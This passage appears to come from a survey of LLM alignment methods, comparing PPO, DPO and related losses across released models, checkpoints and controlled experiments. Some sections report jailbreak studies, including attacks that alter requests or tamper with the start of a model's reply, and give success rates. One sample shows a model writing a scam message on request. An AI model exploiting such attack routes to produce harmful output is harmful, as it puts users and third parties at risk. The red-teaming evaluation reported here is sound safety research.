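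Some of the study's other results depended much more on the definition of success. The first version reported that attacks seeking copyrighted text had a 100% success rate against every generation, but under the stricter count the rates are between 16% and 34%. When Mitra reused prompts found for one generation on the others, Gemma 3 failed to refuse about 45% of them but gave answers judged harmful to only 4.5% to 6.7%.

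## What have comparisons of released models found?

Most comparisons of released models come from developers' papers announcing their own models. In 2023, one such paper presented a model trained with PPO as better than competing open models, and another did the same for a model trained with DPO.

### Llama 2-Chat and its rivals

To measure helpfulness, Touvron and colleagues had people compare Llama 2-Chat's answers with those of other chat models on more than 4,000 prompts. Meta gathered the single-turn prompts by hand. For the longer conversations, its annotators chatted with ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat or both. Three annotators saw each pair of answers in random order and marked a preference on a seven-point scale. Llama 2-Chat 7B won on 60% of prompts against MPT-7B-chat, the only other open model of its size in the test. The 34B version won on more than 75% against Vicuna 33B and Falcon 40B.

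The safety test used about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Three annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it a 1 or a 2. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to or lower than that of every other model tested, and MPT and Vicuna had the highest rates. Automatic tests of the 7B models showed larger gaps. On TruthfulQA, 57% of Llama 2-Chat's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 30% for MPT and 28% for Falcon. On ToxiGen, MPT produced toxic text 16% of the time, Falcon 8% and Llama 2-Chat practically never.

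Meta evaluated its own model, and some of its choices probably helped Llama 2-Chat. It gave Llama 2-Chat and Falcon a long system prompt that forbids harmful, unethical or toxic content, while MPT and Vicuna got short prompts that don't mention safety. When Meta removed ChatGPT's system prompt, the 70B Llama 2-Chat's win rate against ChatGPT rose from 36% to 44%. Touvron and colleagues also warn that their content standards were probably biased towards their own models. But they think limiting answers to 1,000 tokens in the comparisons with open models may have hurt Llama 2-Chat.

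Falcon's violation rate was close to that of the 34B Llama 2-Chat, but its average rating, which also reflected helpfulness, was much lower. Falcon usually replied in one or two sentences, which made its replies less likely to be harmful but also less useful.

These results are weak evidence about PPO, because Llama 2-Chat 7B had a much stronger base model than MPT and Meta had collected over a million human preference judgements for its training. Meta's internal comparisons are better evidence, because they follow one line of models from SFT through five rounds of RLHF. The win rate against ChatGPT rose over those rounds, and the last version won more than 60% of the time with GPT-4 as judge. Its advantage was larger when scored by Meta's own reward models, which had guided the training.

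### Zephyr-7B and its DPO stage

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) made the corresponding case for DPO. They applied SFT to Mistral 7B using about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. They built the preference pairs from 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models that GPT-4 had rated. Each pair used the top-rated answer as the preferred one and a randomly chosen answer from the other three as the rejected one. The process needed no human labels and only a few hours of training.

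| 7B model | Last training stage | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Tuned-α | SFT | 2.75 | – | 24.4 |
| MPT-Chat | SFT | 5.42 | – | 37.6 |
| Xwin-LM v0.1 | PPO | 6.19 | 87.8% | 50.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | SFT | 6.84 | – | 55.4 |
| Zephyr | DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% | 61.4 |

Zephyr beat the 70B Llama 2-Chat on MT-Bench, by 7.34 to 6.86, but not on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval results here are from the benchmark's first version, which used an older and weaker baseline.

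A good part of Zephyr's advantage over Xwin-LM probably came from its base model, Mistral 7B, rather than from being trained with DPO instead of PPO. Mistral-Instruct, which had no preference training according to the table, also beat Xwin-LM. Zephyr's lead was 11 points on MMLU, which depends mostly on pretraining.

A smaller experiment in the same paper can be used to estimate how much of Zephyr's MT-Bench lead over Xwin-LM existed before DPO. Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in several ways and found that SFT alone scored 6.64, which accounts for 0.45 of the 1.15-point lead. One pass of DPO through the preference data raised the score to 7.00, and the released model had three passes. The AlpacaEval win rate rose only from 85.7% to 86.1%, less than the standard error of about 1.2 points. Tunstall and colleagues describe a large increase on both benchmarks, but their figures support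 this only for MT-Bench.

They gave another copy a second round of SFT, on the preferred answers from the DPO data. It scored 6.19, lower than before that round. The gain on MT-Bench therefore seems to come from DPO's contrast between good and bad answers, not simply from training on more good answers.

GPT-4 rated the training answers and also judged both chat benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is biased towards models distilled from it. They didn't consider safety, so "alignment" in their paper means helpfulness. In one of their samples, the DPO model writes a scam text message on request and adds a disclaimer.

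### The Huawei study of 32 models

Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei made a much larger comparison in January 2026. They tested 32 open-weight models from thirteen families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on five sets of safety prompts. Two of the sets already contained jailbreaks, 56 kinds in all. The researchers then added their own attacks, some that altered the user's request and others that tampered with the beginning of the model's reply. The study took 4.6 million calls to the models.

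Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a safety classifier from Alibaba, graded every response nine times, and the majority verdict counted. Voting removes much of the randomness. In one example, the classifier read a model's reasoning followed by a plain refusal and labeled the reasoning safe only about 80% of the time. If the nine verdicts are independent, majority voting cuts that 20% error rate to about 2%. But voting raises the error rate when the classifier is wrong more than half the time. If it wrongly flags a type of answer 60% of the time, a majority of nine will flag it about 73% of the time.

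The ranking averages each model's worst result on each of the five datasets. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B ranked safest, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The safest families were GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Gemma 3. The most vulnerable were ByteDance's Seed-OSS, the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Mistral 7B v0.3.

Newer models were not always safer. Huawei's own openPangu-Embedded-7B, from September 2025, did worse than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which came out more than a year earlier. Larger models were not generally safer either.

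### Does reasoning explain the ranking?

Li, Zhen and colleagues attribute much of the top models' safety to reasoning. They suggest that a model that writes out its reasoning can detect when it is moving towards a harmful answer and correct itself. The three safest models all reason, but they are also all mixtures of experts, and two come from OpenAI, so the architecture or OpenAI's training data could explain the ranking just as well.

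The study also tests some models with reasoning both on and off, which is a better comparison because the developer, data and architecture stay the same. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for four of these models on SORRY-Bench, without the researchers' added attacks.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, final answer only | Reasoning on, reasoning and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
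| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

Reasoning made the three Qwen models less safe and GLM-4.5-Air safer. Most of the average increase in harmful output disappears when only the final answer is scored. Some of the apparent harm in the reasoning may come from errors by the judge, which the researchers found tends to flag reasoning that merely discusses a harmful request.

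Reasoning did help when the researchers tampered with the beginning of the reply. In the strongest version of that attack, the average ASR was 5.8 points lower for models in reasoning mode than for those without it. GPT-OSS-120B gave no harmful responses on AdvBench with reasoning on, and had an ASR of 35.2% with it off. This comparison is a little artificial, since GPT-OSS normally reasons and the researchers had to edit its input to suppress this. In one of their examples, GPT-OSS-20B reasoned anyway.

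Each model's score in the ranking depends on its worst condition, which was generally the strongest tampering attack. Reasoning helps most against that attack, so a ranking based on ordinary harmful requests might have been less favourable to reasoning models.

Reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole ranking. Seed-OSS and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also reason, yet they rank near the bottom, while Gemma 3 27B does not reason and is in the top five. Mistral released a 14B model with and without reasoning, and the version without it was consistently safer, although Li, Zhen and colleagues saw this in no other family. Architecture is not a convincing explanation either, because Gemma 3 27B is dense, and so is Gemma 3 12B, which beat several large mixtures of experts.

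That leaves the developer's safety training as the most plausible main cause, and Li, Zhen and colleagues suggest that differences between families may reflect how much each company invests in safety. They can't test this, because the companies' safety data and methods aren't comparable. The study supports the narrower conclusion that reasoning makes many models harder to manipulate through the start of their replies, but can make them somewhat less safe in other ways.

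### Released models with a shared starting point

Some comparisons of released models have fewer confounders because one model was trained from the other or both were trained from the same base model.

DeepSeek made several reasoning models by using SFT to train existing Llama and Qwen models on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Li, Zhen and colleagues compared the 70B Llama version with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which they identify as its starting model. Under an attack that altered the request, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 7.9% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and 58.6% for DeepSeek's version. If they have the right starting model, the two share the same size and pretraining, so the extra SFT must have caused the increase. The comparison can't separate the effect of SFT as a method from the effect of this dataset. SFT on reasoning examples that included plenty of refusals might have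 had a different effect.

A similar loss can occur even when preference scores rise. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested Nemotron 70B, which Nvidia had trained from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Nemotron's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 66.1%, up from 33.4% for the Llama model, but its average score on six safety tests fell from 76.5 to 69.0.

Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both start from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, and both developers used SFT and DPO. After its DPO stage, Tülu 3 averaged 87.2 on the safety tests, while Meta's model averaged 75.2. The names of the methods alone don't explain this 12-point difference. Data is a likely reason, since Tülu 3's SFT set included about 111,000 prompts on safety and on requests a model should decline. But the Allen Institute, which developed Tülu 3, also chose the tests and used them to guide development. For most skills,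 it kept a second set of tests that it didn't look at until development was over, but it had none for safety.

Comparisons between successive versions from one developer range from almost useless to very informative. Mistral's 14B model of December 2025 had a much lower ASR in the Huawei study than Mistral 7B v0.3, but it is twice the size and probably differs in most other respects. Successive generations of Gemma probably differ in most respects too. Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, also from the Allen Institute, are far more alike. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) explains that the second model was made by continuing the first model's reinforcement learning run from 750 steps to 2,300.

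The longer run raised the score on the instruction-following test IFBench from 47.6 to 68.1 and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 74.2% to 69.1%. The safety average rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Ettinger and colleagues don't comment on that rise in their comparison of the two versions, and they describe most of the other benchmarks as largely unchanged. Because the two versions share the same base model and earlier training stages, the additional reinforcement learning is the obvious explanation for the changes, at least for this model and this set of training problems.

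### Checkpoints from each training stage

A few developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after every stage of post-training, so anyone can measure a model before and after its DPO stage without training anything. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists ten such series of checkpoints from the Olmo, Tülu and Zephyr families, for models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

The scores for Tülu 3 8B show what this makes visible.

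| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Safety (six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of all tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |

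DPO produced most of the improvement after SFT, including nearly all of the gain in AlpacaEval 2. Reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards slightly improved mathematics and instruction following, which it trained directly. The safety score fell at both stages while the overall average rose. The finished model still scored ten points higher on safety than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so a comparison of the finished models alone would not show that later training had lowered its score.

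DPO does not always have this effect on safety, even at the same institute:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

DPO lowered the safety average in all three Tülu models and raised it slightly in both Olmo models. Only the direction of these changes is comparable, because the two families may not use identical safety tests. The families also differ in base model, preference data and the use of reasoning. The smaller Tülu models had very high scores after SFT, which left more room to fall than to rise. A researcher who studied only one family could easily have drawn the wrong general conclusion about DPO.

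The difference between two checkpoints depends on the method, the data used with it, and the training stages that came before. For example, Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved Olmo 3 more when it followed DPO than when it came straight after SFT. Developers also order the stages differently. Reinforcement learning comes before DPO in Apertus 1.5 8B, one of several series followed in *Represented but misread* (2026), but after DPO in Olmo 2 and Olmo 3.

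A checkpoint's training history can be easy to get wrong. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) explains that Olmo 3 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think went through the same SFT on reasoning examples before they split, although they seem to be separate branches. Comparing the base model with the Instruct SFT checkpoint therefore measures the combined effect of two rounds of SFT.

Base models cause another problem because they don't reliably answer questions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) addresses this by showing the base models three worked examples first, once with the original formatting and once without it. This helps separate the effects of formatting and training, but the base models still get examples that the later checkpoints don't.

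*Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, uses 21 released checkpoints: a base model, an SFT model and a further aligned model from each of seven series. If the last stage changes behaviour in the same direction in most series, one developer's unusual data is unlikely to be the cause. Only four of the seven series use DPO for that stage, so the study provides better evidence about preference training in general than about DPO in particular.

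### Why released models are still worth comparing

Few researchers can afford to repeat the full post-training recipes used for released models. Meta collected about 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, and Lambert and colleagues used more than 900,000 prompts for SFT alone. Post-training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, which would cost roughly $440,000 at the rental price Ettinger and colleagues assume. A method that needs this much data or tuning could do poorly in a small experiment and still be the better choice for a large developer.

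Developers also have a strong incentive to make their chosen method work. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings. In a controlled comparison, one research team must tune all the methods, and may know one much better than the others.

Released models are the ones people use, so their faults matter even when nobody can explain them. In the Huawei study, the attack success rate against Seed-OSS-36B rose from 0.6% to 96.5% when the researchers tampered with the start of its replies. A company that plans to let customers supply the opening words of a reply needs to know about this weakness, whichever part of training caused it.

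## How is a comparison run in which only the alignment method changes?

A careful controlled comparison of alignment methods has seven steps.

1. Choose a base model.
2. Give it SFT once and save the result. Every method starts from this checkpoint.
3. Fix the preference data, so that every method gets the same prompts, answers and labels.
4. Train one copy of the checkpoint with each method.
5. Repeat the training under other settings, such as different learning rates and values of $\beta$, with the same search budget for each method.
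6. Choose each method's best setting by its results on held-out prompts, which appear in neither the training data nor the final test.
7. Run the final test once on each chosen model.

Some studies start from a released chat model instead, which skips the SFT stage but brings in whatever preference training the developer has already done. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried both starting points in *Pre-DPO*. SimPO beat DPO by 34.7% to 24.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 when training started from the Qwen 2.5 7B base model, but DPO was slightly ahead, by 52.2% to 51.7%, when it started from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct.

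However, the preference data had also changed. The base model trained on ready-made pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The Instruct model wrote its own answers, and a reward model picked the best and worst. The two answers in these pairs were closer in length, which may have removed an advantage for SimPO, whose loss corrects for length. Because two things changed at once, the experiment can't show which one closed the gap.

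### What the researcher cannot hold equal

Unlike DPO, PPO needs a reward model. If the researcher fits the reward model to the preference pairs that DPO uses, both methods use the same information. A ready-made reward model may be better, but it brings in preferences from data that the DPO model wasn't trained on.

The training answers differ too. PPO and GRPO can use the same prompts as DPO but not the same answers, because they are online methods, which train on answers the model has just written. Training DPO on pairs written by the starting model, as Pan and colleagues did for their Instruct models, narrows this difference but doesn't remove it, because those pairs stay fixed while the model changes. Comparing only offline methods, which train on a fixed set of answers, avoids the problem.

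Computing time and memory use vary even among offline methods. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, timed several of them on the same four graphics cards. SimPO took 6.2 hours, DPO nearly 8, and a DPO variant with a changing reference model about 10. DPO also took as much as 82% of the cards' memory, compared with roughly 62% for SimPO, which has no reference model to store.

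### Equal data, equal compute or equal KL

Some differences always remain, so researchers must decide what to hold equal for a fair comparison. The simplest standard is equal data, where every method uses the same pairs the same number of times. This suits a developer with a limited supply of human labels, but it favours methods that use more computation on each pair.

Pan and colleagues proposed Pre-DPO, which trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then goes back to the starting checkpoint and trains again, using the first trained model as the reference model. Because this takes two rounds of training, they also gave ordinary DPO two passes through the data to meet the equal-compute standard.

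| Starting model | DPO, one pass | DPO, two passes | Pre-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, after SFT | 10.5% | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3% | 35.2% | 39.3% |

The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Extra training alone did little to raise them, so it doesn't explain Pre-DPO's lead. But the comparison equalized only the training. Pre-DPO's settings were tuned in each of its two rounds, while the published list of best settings has no separate entry for two-pass DPO.

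A third standard is equal distance from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. A model that moves further from its starting checkpoint has more room to gain on the target benchmark and more room to lose abilities it already had. Suppose that a researcher trains a new method and DPO with several values of $\beta$ and gets these win rates:

| KL from the starting model | New method | DPO |
|---|---|---|
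| 5 | 16% | 18% |
| 10 | 21% | 21% |
| 20 | 25% | 23% |

The new method's best score is two points higher than DPO's, but the full table shows that DPO is better for a developer who wants to change the model as little as possible. A paper that reported only the best scores would leave out this result.

Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted win rate against KL in this way for Llama 3.1 8B. The methods with the best overall scores also reached higher win rates on this plot, but the confidence intervals overlapped. KL is an imperfect measure of distance because it adds up over the tokens of an answer, so it tends to be larger for models that write longer answers. It also doesn't distinguish useful changes, such as learning to refuse fraud, from harmful ones, such as forgetting some arithmetic.

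Equal data seems the best default for comparing methods that use the same preference pairs, if the researcher reports compute and KL alongside the scores. When comparing PPO with DPO, the training answers can't match, but the researcher can at least enforce equal compute.

### Eight preference losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues applied most of this protocol to eight offline methods: DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO and the less common APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT. In the main experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on 207,865 UltraChat conversations, then did preference training on 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs. They repeated this with Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They also trained the 3B model to summarize Reddit posts, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B to solve math problems. Each run took three to six hours on eight GPUs, and the whole study used 651 GPU-days.

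As published, ORPO and ASFT did not fit the protocol because both combine SFT and preference training in a single loss. A preliminary experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, using only UltraFeedback, tested whether combining the two helps. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage with the combined loss, as published | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| SFT, then the combined loss | 13.4% | 11.4% |
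| SFT, then the preference term alone | 24.1% | 16.4% |

DPO scored 23.4% after the same SFT. ORPO's lead is within the margin of error, and DPO was ahead on Arena-Hard, by 17.5% to 15.3%, so the two are about equal. As the middle row shows, adding an SFT stage brought the improvement only when the researchers also removed the SFT term from the second stage.

Their explanation is that ORPO's preference term already contains an SFT loss. Write $a$ for the probability of the preferred answer and $b$ for that of the rejected one, both averaged per token. ORPO compares the odds $a/(1-a)$ and $b/(1-b)$, and its preference term works out as

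$$-\log a \;-\; \log(1-b) \;+\; \log\big[a(1-b) + b(1-a)\big]$$

The first part, $-\log a$, is the SFT loss on the preferred answer, so another SFT term looks redundant. But the last part partly offsets the first, so the algebra doesn't prove that the extra term is redundant.

The search covered 24 settings for the one-stage form, which is the published design (three learning rates, four weights for the preference term, and one or two passes through the data), but only three learning rates for the two-stage form. More tuning therefore can't explain the two-stage form's advantage. However, one-stage ORPO did best at the highest learning rate and the highest weight in its grid, so values beyond the grid might have done better still.

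Using two stages also removes ORPO's main attraction, which is saving a training stage. The experiment shows that ORPO's loss can match DPO's in a two-stage setup, but it doesn't show that ORPO as published can match DPO.

### What tuning β changed

The published forms of ORPO and ASFT have no $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one that multiplies the log-odds of each answer, so $\beta = 1$ gives the original loss. They compared the best result at $\beta = 1$ with the best from a search over $\beta$. On Llama 3.1 8B, tuning $\beta$ raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3.

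Tuning had a much larger effect in summarization, where GPT-4o compared the 3B model's summaries with reference summaries. ORPO gained 7.0 points and ASFT gained 43.4, reaching a win rate of 87.2%. Without tuning, ASFT would have been at about 44%, not far above the SFT model's 35.6%. Researchers who used untuned ASFT as a baseline would have concluded that it hardly worked, although the tuned version came within 4 points of DPO's 91.2%.

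### Pairwise and pointwise losses

For the full comparison, the researchers planned to test at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates per method. The grids they ran on Llama 3.1 8B were less even, partly because they dropped a learning rate that looked unpromising for DPO and IPO, and used only one learning rate for SimPO.

| Method | Type of loss | Settings | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
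|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 26.8% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 28.2% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 27.7% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 28.3% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 23.2% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 23.2% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 20.8% | 13.5% |

A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss has one term that raises the preferred answer's score and another that lowers the rejected answer's. All four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones, by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. Scoring answers by comparison with a reference model, as DPO does, was not consistently better or worse than scoring them by their odds, as ORPO does.

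The uneven search is unlikely to have caused this result, because the pointwise methods were tried with 112 settings in total and the pairwise methods with only 67. The ranking within the pairwise group is much less certain. ORPO had the best single result, but its three best settings averaged 25.7%, below DPO's 26.2%.

Each method's score in the table is also the highest from its search on the same benchmark. The study skipped the protocol's held-out selection, so the absolute scores are probably a little too high. This doesn't undermine the main finding, because every pairwise method averaged higher across the three settings than every pointwise method.

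The researchers report $p = 0.014$ for the split, from a permutation test. The test goes through every way of dividing the eight methods into two groups of four, of which there are

$$\binom{8}{4} = 70$$

and counts how many give a difference between group averages at least as large as the real one. Only the real division did, so $p = 1/70 \approx 0.014$. This is the smallest value the test can return with eight methods. It would have been the same if the pairwise methods had led by a twentieth of a point, so long as they took the top four places. The test also doesn't measure how much the scores would change if the researchers trained the models again with new seeds. The same $p$ appears for four different scores at 8B, but all four come from the same eight models, so they are not four independent confirmations.

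The eight methods differ in more than the type of loss, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment to compare loss types more cleanly. They put the same scoring rule, from a method called AlphaPO, into both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. With Qwen 2.5 14B, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% on six mathematics tests and the pointwise version 29.2%. With a second scoring rule, the pairwise version averaged 28.4% and the pointwise version 27.5%. These tests have fixed answers, so a judge's preferences can't explain the gaps. At 7B the gaps were only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

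### Why pairwise losses might do better

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste effort on the overall level of the scores. Suppose a model gives the preferred answer a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1, with $\beta = 1$. The ranking is right, and the pairwise loss is $-\log\sigma(3-1) \approx 0.13$. A pointwise loss like ASFT's is

$$-\log\sigma(3) - \log\sigma(-1) \approx 0.05 + 1.31 = 1.36$$

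If the model lowers both scores by 2, to 1 and −1, the ranking and the pairwise loss stay the same, but the pointwise loss falls to 0.63. Pointwise training therefore rewards the model for shifting the scores of both answers even when this does not improve the ranking.

The answers to some prompts all tend to score high, or all tend to score low. According to the researchers, a pointwise loss makes the model unlearn these prompt-level differences, leaving less capacity for correcting the pairs it still ranks wrongly. The model has enough capacity for both on an easy task and too little for either on a very hard one, so the type of loss should matter most on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

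They tested this by training tiny networks to score artificial answers. When the prompts had no built-in differences in score level, all the losses did equally well. When half the prompts had raised scores, pairwise losses did better in a network with three hidden units, but the gap vanished with more than four hidden units. In the real 8B models, scores also varied more from prompt to prompt after pairwise training, as the explanation predicts. The 3B results were mixed.

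This mechanism is plausible, and the point about shifting scores follows directly from the formulas. The explanation based on difficulty is weaker. The researchers attribute the small differences they saw on both tasks to summarization being easy for the 3B model and UltraFeedback being hard for it. But they have no separate measure of difficulty, and almost any pattern of gaps would fit if one could label tasks easy or hard after seeing the results. They also limit the explanation to fixed preference pairs, so it may not apply to online training.

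The SFT stage can also affect the ranking. When the researchers used only 3% of UltraChat for SFT, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO, but it came last when they used the full dataset. All the methods got most of their benefit from 5% to 10% of the data, so a shared SFT stage doesn't need to be large, but a very small one could produce a misleading ranking.

### How much the settings matter for DPO

Mahadik and colleagues varied only DPO's settings. They gave five sizes of Qwen3 model the same SFT, then ran DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs. Every size got the same nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three values of $\beta$ (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). Extra settings brought the total to between 10 and 18 per size. They then repeated the nine-setting grid on UltraFeedback.

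The choice of settings mattered more than the decision to use DPO. For the 4B model, the best setting scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, which implies a win rate of about 84%. It scored 176 points above the SFT model, a win rate of 73%, while the worst settings scored below the SFT model. Liao and colleagues found something similar with Mistral 7B on MT-Bench, where one value of $\beta$ worked fairly well for DPO and some others made the model worse.

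### Why validation loss is a poor guide

A cheap way to choose settings is validation loss, the DPO loss on preference pairs kept out of training. It requires no new answers and no judge. To see how well this works, Mahadik and colleagues calculated the regret of each choice:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{score of the chosen setting}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

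A regret of 0 means the chosen setting was the best in the grid, and 1 means it was the worst. Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50 on fixed-answer benchmarks. Picking a setting at random would do about as well if the scores were evenly spread. For the 0.6B model, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst one for chat.

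One problem is that $\beta$ appears in the loss itself, so changing $\beta$ changes the loss even when the model stays the same. Suppose training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers by 5. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(0.05) \approx 0.67$ with $\beta = 0.01$, and $-\log\sigma(0.2) \approx 0.60$ with $\beta = 0.04$.

Even among runs with the same $\beta$, the correlation between low validation loss and good benchmark results ranged from −0.67 for the smallest model to 0.67 for the largest, so differences in $\beta$ don't fully explain why loss fails to predict those results reliably. A more basic reason is probably that validation loss measures how well a model ranks existing answers, while the benchmarks mostly test answers it writes itself. The protocol's held-out data should therefore be prompts that the model answers, with the answers scored as in the final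 test.

Tuning this way takes a lot of compute. The study reports that a full DPO run of the 8B model took about 105 GPU-hours on the larger dataset, so 24 settings would take about 2,500 GPU-hours for each method. A researcher could reduce this by starting all 24 runs and finishing only the most promising, as long as they do the same for every method. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings had a correlation of between 0.63 and 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size.

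### What happens when the baseline is not tuned

Researchers who propose a new method usually tune its settings, but they may be tempted to run older methods with settings copied from an earlier paper, and these can be very bad. Mahadik and colleagues found that the 8B model's best DPO setting on each of two preference datasets was the worst of the nine on the other. The same happened at 14B. UltraFeedback is less than a quarter the size of the other dataset, so training on it takes far fewer steps, which may be why it favoured a higher learning rate. The study used only one seed per setting, and many of the best values were at the edge of the grid, so the exact gap in performance between the copied and best settings is uncertain, but a researcher who copied those settings would still have tested DPO at close to its worst.

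An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a new method is no better than DPO. For both, win rates under different settings average 20%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The researcher tries 24 settings of the new method and reports the best, but runs DPO with one setting, which is no better or worse than a random choice. There are 25 scores in all, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The new method will therefore appear to win with probability

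$$\frac{24}{24+1} = 96\%$$

The expected size of the win is also large. With normally distributed scores, the best of 24 settings is on average 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the new method about 25.8% against 20% for DPO. This 5.8-point gap is larger than the one between pairwise and pointwise losses on Llama 3.1 8B. The new method would still win 80% of the time if DPO had six settings, and 50% of the time if both had 24.

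Testing the chosen model on fresh prompts would remove only part of the error. If 64% of the variance between scores came from real differences between settings and the rest from chance in the test, the chosen model would score about 23.7% on average on a new test. The 2.1-point drop would be the part of its original score due to chance, which is why the protocol separates selection from the final test. The other 3.7 points are a real advantage of a tuned model over an untuned one. They would remain however many new tests were run, and only tuning DPO equally would show that the new method had not caused them.

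The example treats the baseline more harshly than most published work does, since a sensible default is usually better than a random setting and many papers tune their baselines. Pan and colleagues tried seven values of $\beta$ for DPO at one learning rate, then tried the best two values at four more learning rates. That makes 15 runs, compared with 20 for SimPO, which has an extra setting to tune. But a two-step search can miss good combinations, and Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching over the learning rate and $\beta$ together.

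Liao and colleagues tuned each older method extensively within its recommended range of settings. This is much better than using a single default, but the recommended ranges come from earlier models and datasets and may leave out the best values. With Mistral 7B, they got 21.5% for SimPO and 11.8% for IPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Gorbatovski and colleagues started from the same base model and also used UltraChat and UltraFeedback, but they searched their own grid of settings and got 23.1% for SimPO and 24.5% for IPO. The two studies may differ in other details of training and testing, but the most likely reason that IPO's score more than doubled while SimPO's barely changed is that Liao and colleagues never found good settings for IPO.

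## Which method wins when the starting model and the data are fixed?

PPO scored higher than DPO on helpfulness in two 2024 studies, but DPO scored higher in a larger 2025 study. The two methods usually get similar scores on safety, where the choice of training data often matters more than the choice between them.

### PPO ahead of DPO in 2024

In early 2024, DPO models led many academic benchmarks, although OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* whether DPO was better or whether researchers were failing to get the best performance from PPO. They found three changes that improved PPO: using larger batches, rescaling the advantages within each batch, and letting the reference model slowly follow the model in training.

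The three changes to PPO had little effect on conversation but a large effect on programming. On the introductory problems of APPS, a set of programming tasks, a 34B Code Llama model solved 38.6% after SFT (counting a problem as solved if any of five attempts worked). Basic PPO lowered this to 18.0%, while PPO with all three changes raised it to 44.4%.

Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on conversation by training Llama 2 7B with each method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%. The rest were ties.

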